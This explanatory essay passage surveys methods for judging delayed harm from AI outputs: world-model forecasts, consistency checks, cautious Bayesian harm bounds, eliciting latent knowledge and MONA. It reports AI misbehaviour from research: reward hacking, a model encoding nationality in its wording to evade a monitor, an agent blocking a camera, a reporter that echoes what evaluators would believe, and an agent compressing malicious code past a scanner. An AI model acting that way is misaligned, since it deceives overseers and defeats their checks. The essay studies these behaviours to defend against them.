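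Their probability scale would also have been too coarse for a threshold of one in 100,000. It went up in steps of 10 percentage points, and the researchers told forecasters to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of the forecasts were zero. A judge who tests a world model needs a scale fine enough to distinguish one in 1,000 from one in a million.

### Checking forecasts against each other

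A judge can't score a forecast about 2031 today, but can check whether it is consistent with the model's other forecasts. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023 and found that GPT-4 often failed simple checks. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues developed it into ten tests.

The simplest test checks whether the probabilities a model gives for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that an auditor will need the deleted logs within two years, and in a separate conversation gives an 80% chance that no auditor will. These add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. Someone could profit from the mistake by selling the model two tickets at those odds. One would sell for $0.30 and pay $1 if an auditor needs the logs, and the other would sell for $0.80 and pay $1 if no auditor does. The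 seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened.

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee in a somewhat more complicated market. Their measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, which suits rare harms. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite miss the correct total of 100% by ten points, as do forecasts of 89% and 1%, but the second pair's score is more than five times as bad.

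For causal chains, the most useful test is

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B)

Suppose the model forecasts a 20% chance that another team copies the folder-emptying program and, if it does, a 50% chance that nobody on that team adds the missing check. Its forecast for both events happening should then be 10%. A forecast of 2% would show that the model isn't reasoning consistently about the chain. The researchers also use a three-event version of this test, and a judge could extend it to six.

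Forecasts for different horizons should fit together as well. The risk within five years can't be lower than the risk within two. If the risk is 1% each year and the years are independent, it should be about 5% over five years and 63% over a century. When the forecasters studied by Tetlock and colleagues began with a five-year risk of 10% or more, most of them raised it too little for the longer periods. (They may instead have expected the risk to fall later, which would be consistent.)

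To find out whether these checks predict accuracy, Paleka and colleagues tested language models on questions that had since been settled. They excluded any forecaster that did worse than random guessing. Among the rest, violations of the two-event test correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The test with an event and its opposite was less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets of questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed that test more than half the time.

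These correlations come from a small number of models, and better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. The questions also settled within a few months. Paleka and colleagues suggest the relationship may also hold over longer horizons, and they have published 3,000 checks on questions that run until 2028. Nobody will know until then how well those checks predicted accuracy.

A forecast can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. If a model puts all six hospital links at 0.1 and the chain at 10⁻⁶, its numbers are consistent, even if the true probability of every link is 0.2. A model that always answers 50% would pass the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Training a model to be consistent may not help much. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the checks used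 for the adjustment but not reliably better on other checks or on accuracy.

Consistency checks are also uninformative when a judge runs 1,000 rollouts and calculates every probability by counting. The results are automatically consistent, because each rollout either contains an event or doesn't. A world model in which hospital backups never fail would still pass. The checks are informative when the judge asks a model direct questions or compares direct answers with separate rollouts. A contradiction then proves that something is wrong, but even if the results agree, both could be wrong in the same way.

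### Whether the forecasts improve decisions

A forecast prevents harm only if it changes what somebody does. Zhao and colleagues tested an agent under three conditions. In the first, it had no forecasts. In the second, it could ask for a forecast but didn't have to follow it. In the third, a guard checked the agent's actions and made it revise any that looked too risky, as SafePred does. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and world model.

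The table gives the results for no forecasts, optional forecasts and required checks, in that order. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the agent followed HarnessAudit's rules. The completion score includes credit for partly finished tasks. The last column gives the percentage of IS-Bench runs that finished the task and were confirmed safe.

| Agent | HarnessAudit safety | HarnessAudit completion | IS-Bench safe success |
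|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

Required checks raised the safety score of all four agents in HarnessAudit, though GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work. In IS-Bench, only Gemini clearly benefited. Compared with working without forecasts, required checks used 6.3 times as many tokens in HarnessAudit and about three times as many in IS-Bench.

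Forecasts did little good when agents could choose whether to request them. In HarnessAudit, agents requested one in 25% to 47% of tasks and changed their next action after roughly nine out of ten requests. But at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Qwen's safety score fell from 76.8 to 73.4, and it also fell when the researchers used Gemini or DeepSeek as the world model instead.

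Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast in IS-Bench, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available, so the content of the forecasts can't have caused the drop. Qwen's HarnessAudit score without forecasts also varied by two points between sets of runs, so Gemini's gain of 2.7 points on that benchmark is weak evidence of an improvement. The gains of about eight points for Qwen and ten for GLM are more convincing.

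Zhao and colleagues then damaged the forecasts to see whether their content mattered. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score dropped from 82.4 to 71.9. The researchers conclude that agents can become safer without properly using a forecast's content.

This result is narrow because in four of the five kinds of damage, the researchers altered or removed the explanation but kept the world model's verdict on whether the action was risky. The guard could still use that verdict, and only the agent lost the reasons for it. Gemini's safety and completion scores both fell with three of these changes, which suggests the model had been using the explanations.

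The fifth kind of damage reversed the verdict, so the guard blocked actions that the model classified as safe and allowed those it classified as risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score. A judge could also test whether the forecasts add anything by comparing the guard with one that blocks the same share of actions at random.

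All three agents still broke rules when the researchers replaced the forecasts with the real results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score was about ten points higher than with the forecasts, but Qwen's and GLM's stayed about the same. Each trial showed the effect of only one action, while some violations came later in the run.

When a guarded agent does harm, the judge needs to identify where the process failed. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), traces errors through six stages, from the first observation to updating the model. In the payment server case, the judge's description might have left out the audit, or the model might have dropped it during a long run. The model might have predicted the audit's result wrongly. The list of harms might not have included a failed audit, or the agent might have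 deleted the logs despite a warning. Somebody might also have stored the deletion as "harmless" and trained the next model on that label. More accurate predictions would fix only some of these errors.

The survey also warns that searching for the best action favors actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A guard that lets an agent keep revising its proposals can have the same effect. In one IS-Bench run, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The simulated strip had no working switch, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model gave the action a risk of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although its forecast still included the live strip. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

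The model in the first table misses 60% of risky actions. If an agent proposes three risky versions of an action, and the model has an independent 60% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is about 94%. Real revisions resemble each other, so the chance would usually be lower than that, but still higher than 60%. Tests should therefore measure recall on whole runs in which the agent can try again, as well as on separate actions.

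## Trusting forecasts that no test can reach

A world model may do well on every test a judge can run today and still mislead the judge about rare disasters or the next five years. It may predict an event wrongly, perhaps because its training data contained no example of a hospital where several safeguards failed together. Or it may predict the event correctly, but the answer the judge receives may leave it out.

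The two problems need different remedies. A judge who doubts a model's predictions can compare several models and lean toward the pessimistic ones. This comparison doesn't help if a model predicts correctly but gives misleading answers.

### Judging by a cautious but plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) address the first problem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on how dangerous an action is, the majority may outvote the member who is right. But if the committee adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate, the true danger can't be higher than that estimate.

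In practice, some theories fit the data better than others, so the judge should weight them. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which is the judge's confidence in it before seeing any data. The judge multiplies that weight by the probability of what happened under that theory, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose the judge has three theories about the bank whose agent wants to delete its payment logs. The table gives each theory's weight and how much the deletion would raise the chance of a loss if that theory were true.

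| Theory | Weight | Added risk | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank has another copy of the logs | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| No other copy, and no audit is coming | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.00008 |
| No other copy, and an audit is coming | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

The products add up to a weighted average risk of about 0.4%. The threshold for this deletion was 1 percentage point, so a judge who uses the average will label it harmless. Bengio and colleagues' first rule is to use the risk from the theory with the largest product. Here that is the third theory, which puts the risk at 20%, so a judge who follows the rule will label the deletion harmful.

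A theorem supports the rule when the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. It also assumes that the theories can be listed one by one, that no two are the same, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, there comes a point after which the true risk is never higher than the risk the rule gives.

The proof takes two steps. With enough data, the true theory ends up with the largest weight. Write w for a theory's weight and h for its risk, and let t be the true theory and c the one the rule chooses. Then

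w(t) × h(c) ≥ w(c) × h(c) ≥ w(t) × h(t)

The first inequality holds because t has the largest weight, and the second because c has the largest product. Dividing by w(t) leaves h(c) ≥ h(t).

The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes, and the rule can fail before there is enough. Suppose a fourth theory is true, and under it the deletion is certain to cause a loss. Suppose also that this theory has a weight of only 0.001, taken from the third theory. Its product is then 0.001, while the third theory's is 0.0038, so the rule would still give 20% when the true risk is 100%.

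### When the data are not independent

An agent's observations usually depend on one another, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Bengio and colleagues use a different rule for this case. The judge sorts the theories from heaviest to lightest and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that theory and all the heavier ones. The judge then takes the highest risk among the remaining theories.

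Let δ be the chance of failure that the judge will accept. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the highest risk in the set, however long the judge collects data.

This works because the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its weight. As data arrive, 1 divided by its weight does not rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So if the true theory starts with a weight of 1/3, the chance that its weight ever falls below 1/60 is at most 5%.

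Suppose the three theories about the bank started with equal weights. For 95% confidence, α must be below 1/60, or about 0.0167. With α at 0.016, the third theory stays in the set because its weight is 2% of the total, and the highest risk in the set is 20%. For 90% confidence, α can be 0.03, at which point the third theory drops out and the highest remaining risk is 0.1%. Lowering the judge's required confidence from 95% to 90% can therefore change the label from harmful to harmless.

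The largest-product rule is weaker here. Bengio and colleagues prove only that the true risk is at most the largest product divided by (δ × the true theory's prior weight). At 95% confidence, this limit is 0.004 ÷ (1/60), or 24%. With a smaller prior weight, it can easily exceed 100% and become useless.

Bengio and colleagues bound the risk itself, but the general rule also works for the increase in risk over a baseline. If the true theory is in the set, the true increase can't be higher than the largest increase predicted by any theory in the set.

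The cautious figure isn't clearly a better choice than the average. If the weights are right, the average gives the expected loss, the quantity the threshold was meant for. The cautious figure is more useful to a judge who doubts the weights. When the two figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold, as they do for the log deletion, a sensible label is "undetermined" until somebody finds out whether an audit is coming.

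### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features that the player can see. A lever's average payout is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and random noise is added to each payout. The game lasts up to 25 turns, but if any payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all the theories start with equal weights.

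A guard vetoed any lever whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold. The researchers compared several guards over 10,000 games. One guard used the weighted average of all the theories. It prevented every explosion when the threshold was low, but explosions were frequent when the threshold was high.

The performance of the guard that used the general rule depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, it vetoed nearly every lever, so the machine rarely exploded but the player won little. When α was close to 1, it vetoed very little and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as the average. The largest-product guard was about as cautious as the general rule with a low α.

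The theorem's guarantee applies here only if α is below 1/1,024, which makes the guard very cautious. The test was also easy, because the true theory was always on the list and a computer could calculate every weight exactly. Caution will probably have even larger drawbacks at a bank than it did in this test with 1,024 theories and a slot machine.

The researchers also tried a guard that had access to the hidden list. With a threshold of 10%, even this guard allowed many explosions. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion, so a judge who labels an agent's actions one at a time needs a much lower threshold than one who labels the whole run.

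### What the guarantee depends on

Both theorems require the true theory to be among those the judge considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the harm bound, argues that this makes the guarantee circular. To confirm that the judge's list contains the true theory, somebody would have to verify that the system's model of the world is good enough, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve.

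The objection seems right for delayed harm. Suppose every theory on the judge's list assumes that a hospital's safeguards fail independently, but the same overworked person looks after all of them. Even the most pessimistic theory will then greatly underestimate the chance of disaster, however cautiously the judge weighs the listed theories.

According to the critique, there is no graceful fallback when the true theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial one for independent data, where the weight moves to the listed theories that come closest to predicting the observations. But a theory can predict ordinary days at the hospital very well and still be wrong about the disaster. The weights may not settle either. If a coin is fair and the only two theories are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, the judge will swing forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly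 certain of the other.

Even when the true theory is on the list, its small prior weight is a problem. If 20 yes-or-no facts about the bank are in doubt and every combination is equally likely, there are about a million theories. For 95% confidence, α must then be below about one in 21 million. With α that low, a theory that the evidence has made very unlikely would still count, and among a million theories there will often be one in which the deletion leads to disaster. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might help, because the demonstrations would be evidence against theories in which everything is dangerous.

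The calculation is also too big to do exactly. If a judge ran 300 rollouts at ten cents each for every one of those million theories, a single label would cost about $31 million. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to find plausible and cautious theories quickly, or using partial theories that resemble the stories people tell about what could go wrong. But the guarantee covers only the exact calculation, and an agent could exploit errors in the network's approximation.

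Finally, the theorems assume that each theory assigns a probability to H, so somebody must already have decided what counts as harm. If that definition is ambiguous, the judge can treat its meaning as uncertain and keep theories that interpret it differently. This protects against choosing the wrong interpretation too early, as long as the right one is among them.

### World models that people can inspect

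Another way to gain trust in a world model is to build one that experts can examine. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that powerful AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier is a program that proves the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the chance that it won't.

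The world model lets the verifier check what an output leads to as well as what it does. The model can be incomplete, but it should include every future effect that matters to the specification or else overestimate the danger.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. Simulators whose workings nobody can inspect rank near the bottom, and these include most of the language models that judges use for forecasting. A system that learns many possible causal models from data ranks one step higher, and people can test it by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already published. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank above that, followed by models formally proven to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. The top level has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

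One practical suggestion is to have language models write the world model as a program that people can read. An expert on hospital software could then find the line that gives the chance of a failed backup and correct it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone wouldn't be enough, since predicting whether a particular molecule is toxic also requires facts about human cells. Nor could anyone work out from physics which hospitals leave a setting blank.

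People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This would work for the folder-emptying program if the company restricted it to one folder, because the rest of the disk would be safe whatever the hospital's staff did. The approach works badly for log deletion. An auditor might ask for any log at any time, so no deletion would ever pass.

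Critics may object that the world is too complex and chaotic to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

A model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model goes wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks as the horizon grows. With a 0.1% chance of error each day, the guarantee has only about a 48% chance of holding for two years. To keep the chance of failure over the same period below one in 100,000, the daily chance of error would have to be below about one in 73 million.

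They also argue that an AI system can't carry out a complicated plan against humanity unless accurate world models are possible. This is a good reply for deliberate plots. But nobody planned the hospital disaster, and accidents can follow a chain of events that no person or AI system could have predicted.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it gives a judge something to check, but an explicit assumption can still be wrong.

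### What became of the Safeguarded AI program

Dalrymple later launched a £59 million program based on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan included a team to develop machine learning for the purpose, but ARIA stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models were improving faster than expected, so many of the abilities the team would have developed seemed likely to arrive soon anyway.

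According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity. The earlier plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says has proved wrong. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor. Since May 2026 the program has concentrated on tools that help AI agents write formal proofs. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

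ARIA still does some work on modeling the wider world. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. But most of the new work will help judges decide whether a program has a flaw, rather than predict what a hospital will do with a flawed program.

### The guarded diamond

As a shortcut, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a specification could forbid a chatbot from giving advice it "believes" to be harmful, rather than forbidding all harmful advice. Checking this would require a reliable way to find out what the chatbot's model of the world contains. This leads to the second problem, in which the prediction is right but the answer is wrong.

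*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of a diamond in a high-tech vault. An AI system controls the vault's many locks and machines. It considers possible sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose video people like best. Some sequences are far too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the video.

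One of these videos shows the diamond still on its pedestal, but only because a thief has taken it and tampered with the camera. The predictor predicted the video correctly, so its calculations must contain information about the tampering. If people could access that information, they would reject the plan without having to understand how the theft worked. Extra cameras would help, but a cleverer plan might include tampering with those too.

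The obvious solution is to add a reporter, a second part of the neural network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, then hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, this reporter finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. In the simple cases, people are right about the diamond, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. When the video falsely shows the diamond in the vault, the direct translator answers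 "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

The bank could have the same problem. Suppose the agent deletes the logs, an employee steals some money and forges new logs, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. A world model might predict all of this. If the judge asks whether any money will be missing, a direct translator will answer yes, but a human simulator will answer no, because a person who read the forged logs would think none was missing. A judge who relied on the human simulator would then label the deletion harmless, even though the world model had correctly predicted the theft.

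Caution about theories gives only limited protection. In the paper on the harm bound, Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which H means that harm occurred with one in which H means that somebody recorded harm. The two fit the data equally well until the first time the records are wrong, and after that the theory about records fits better. If α is small enough, both theories will probably still be in the judge's set until then. A judge who counts tampering with the records as harm can therefore try to prevent the first case of tampering. After it has happened, the judge can no longer trust the data to correct the mistake.

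### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalized the problem of the two reporters mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). They call an answer honest if the system's own model gives it the highest probability, and truthful if it is correct. For example, a soccer referee relying on assistants who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest decision that is wrong.

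They then consider a system that learns from an evaluator, who scores its answers but can't always see the truth. In one example, which is close to labeling, a system learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct, and later it gets code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. The rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" both fit the training labels perfectly, but they give different answers for the new code.

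Their first theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Any system that gets the best possible score will then reproduce those mistakes, even when its own model contains the right answer. Engineers who are too relaxed about familiar deletion scripts make exactly this kind of mistake. A reporter that learned from their labels would be relaxed about the scripts too. (Random mistakes do less damage, because the system can't predict them.)

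The second theorem, the impossibility result, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. It also assumes that the training method is "indifferent", meaning that it might produce any system that does perfectly in training. Under those conditions, training may produce a system that gives the answers the evaluator would give, rather than an honest system.

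The proof constructs such a system, which always gives the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right in training, so the system gets a perfect score there, and an indifferent method has no basis for rejecting it. In the new situations, where the evaluator is wrong, the system is wrong too.

So even perfect hindsight labels aren't enough for a judge. A developer could train a reporter on thousands of log deletions whose outcomes everyone knows, and the reporter's answers about disasters five years away could still be no better than what people would believe.

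The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training *may* produce the wrong system, not that it will or how often. Real training methods also find some neural networks more easily than others that score equally well, but nobody knows whether they favor the direct translator or the human simulator. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the network's internal workings and reward it for how it reaches an answer, which Friedl and colleagues suggest researching.

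They also simplify by assuming that the people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. A forecast about an unfamiliar future may satisfy neither condition. The first theorem also assumes that an answer affects nothing except its own score, but a judge asks for a forecast in order to act on it.

### Scientist AI

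Bengio's proposal for an honest forecaster is called Scientist AI. In June 2025, he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) published a detailed argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

The system is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true, given its data. Its training data distinguish between "someone claimed that the logs are complete" and "the logs are complete". For each claim, the predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true, so that it learns to explain what people say rather than just imitate it. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it creates no incentive to steer events.

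A guardrail uses the predictor to compare the risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if the answer is withheld. This comparison is close to the harm formula, with withholding as the baseline, but it uses the difference in log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) instead of percentage points. A rise from 10⁻⁶ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ then counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 39%. That makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters, but it could also block an answer that raises a negligible risk only slightly in absolute terms.

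The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by similar training scores, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the chance that training produces one is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous predictor would need to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training rewards that. But they don't measure either number for a real system.

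This argument doesn't cover much of the trouble with delayed harm. It excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it defines safety by what the data support, which may not be true. It also concerns harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause, but one low estimate could be enough to let the folder-emptying program reach a hospital.

The proposal helps more with the second problem. The system can state the assumptions behind a forecast in ordinary language, and its training penalizes it if the probabilities it gives those assumptions are inconsistent. The judge could then read that the forecast assumes forged logs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem of the guarded diamond, because the network may contain information that never appears in its explanations. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply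 to systems like Scientist AI. (Ward is an author of both papers.) The theorem wouldn't rule out an honest Scientist AI if its training favored honest predictors over others that perform equally well, but that still has to be shown in practice.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises the more practical concern that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent by adding software that acts on its answers, which no theorem about training can prevent. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents for later work. The nonprofit LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is now working on these agents and has proposed experiments to test the assumptions behind its argument.

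## Labeling without forecasting the outcome

If nobody can fully trust a long-range forecast, a judge may prefer a rule that needs only facts available when the output appears, such as whether anyone can undo the action or whether an overseer understands it. Researchers have proposed several such rules, mostly for training agents rather than for labeling. Each rule catches some harmful outputs without simulating the next five years but misses some delayed harm.

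### Whether anyone can undo the action

A judge who can't predict what will happen to a payment server may still know whether an agent's action can be undone. For example, the agent can restore the logs if it moved them to cheap storage, but not if it deleted the only copy.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turn this idea into a number. They write R(x; z) for how easily an agent can get from state x to state z. If time doesn't matter, R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get there. Let s be the state after an action and s′ the state if the agent had done nothing. Then

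penalty = average over all states z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

Suppose the server holds only a payment log and a temporary file, and the agent can delete files but not restore them. Each file is either there or gone, which makes four possible states. An agent that does nothing can still reach all four. Deleting the log puts two of the four out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Deleting both files leaves only one reachable state, so the penalty is 0.75. If the agent could restore the log from a backup, the penalty for deleting it would be zero.

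A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to s′. The penalty is 1, the maximum, whether the agent deletes one file or both, so it gives the agent no reason to do less damage.

Relative reachability also counts every state equally, so deleting the temporary file gets a penalty of 0.5 too. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed from the same idea, uses a list of goals instead of states. The penalty is the average change, up or down, in how well the agent could achieve each goal. Suppose the list contains reconstructing last year's payments, freeing disk space and restarting the service, and a goal has a value of 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 otherwise. Deleting the log changes one value out of three, for a penalty of about 0.33, and deleting the temporary file changes none. This ranking is right, but only because the list includes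 reconstructing the payments.

Krakovna and colleagues subtract a multiple of the penalty from the agent's reward instead of forbidding irreversible actions. An agent can then break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty, and still walk around a vase in its way.

The choice of s′ matters as much here as in the harm formula. If s′ is the state at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes made by other people. In one test environment, that means taking a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If s′ is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may then put the vase back, so that it breaks as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. With this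 baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided these behaviors in small grid worlds.

But a comparison made right after the action misses delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has broken nothing yet. To catch such effects, the method simulates the future from both s and s′, with the agent doing nothing, and compares the two futures. These rollouts require a world model. In a grid world, the model is very simple because the belt moves one square per step. For the folder-emptying program, the model would have to include the team that copies the program and the hospital that leaves a setting blank. Without them, the program would look perfectly reversible on the day it's written, because anyone can erase it.

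The rule also blocks too much. People can't unlearn an answer about milling powders, so a judge who blocked everything irreversible would block that answer for the thousands of people who ask for ordinary reasons.

### Whether an overseer approves each step

An overseer can also assess each step before seeing what comes of it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI system takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its developers wouldn't want. For example, it might tamper with a sensor now to collect a false reward later.

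Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it, so an early step that sets up a later hack gets credit for the hack's reward. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score. The score is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, and it must not depend on what actually happens. Training then gives the agent no reason to set up a later hack, even one the overseer would never have noticed.

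Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct but not on how thorough they were. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. The researchers had prompted the model to program badly at the start to leave room for improvement.

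In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in its wording, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model got about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect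 its performance.

In the third environment, a grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

The approval must not be based on outcomes, even simulated ones. In another version of the loan test, the researchers based the approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The hidden signals came back because the model learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summary. Hindsight labels from simulation could fail in the same way if the simulator has to read the model's output. The frozen copy had to read the summary to make a decision, whereas the simulator in the shopping experiments described earlier didn't need to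 see the chatbot's sales talk.

Training with MONA reduces performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such moves. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered limited and mostly detectable.

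MONA also doesn't help when the harm takes only one step. An overseer who sees a full disk and a command to delete old logs will understand the command and approve it. The reviewer who passed the heartbeat code did much the same. Smaller steps help an overseer who would otherwise lose track of a complicated action, but deleting a file is already simple.

MONA also relies on forecasting, because estimating how useful an action will be later is a forecast. The researchers suggest that an overseer could even get this estimate from a prediction market or a research team. MONA rewards the agent based on the overseer's forecast, so the agent can't gain from a plan that only it foresees. But if the overseer's forecast omits the spring audit, training will teach the agent to delete the logs.

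### Refusing what the judge does not understand

A more cautious judge could treat anything unclear as dangerous. The Alignment Research Center would use a trusted, weaker AI system as a detector, and that system could flag any part of an action that is unclear. A developer could go further and allow only kinds of output that someone can check completely, such as a choice from a short list or a program that comes with a proof.

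Labeling without forecasting the outcome works well against hidden tricks. The judge doesn't know which password, if any, matches the 256-bit value in a suspicious line of code, so the judge rejects the line. Nobody has to predict who might use the password or when.

The larger a harmless output is, the more likely the judge is to flag it. Suppose a judge flags any program with a part it doesn't understand, and it fails to understand 1% of the parts of ordinary programs. It will then flag about 87% of harmless programs with 200 independent parts. A useful assistant would trigger the detector constantly, which breaks one of the two requirements Xu set for it.

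Training an agent against such a judge can make the agent's outputs harder to judge. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious emails. If developers penalize it whenever a scanner finds malicious code, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An agent penalized for confusing the judge may likewise learn to write outputs that only seem clear.

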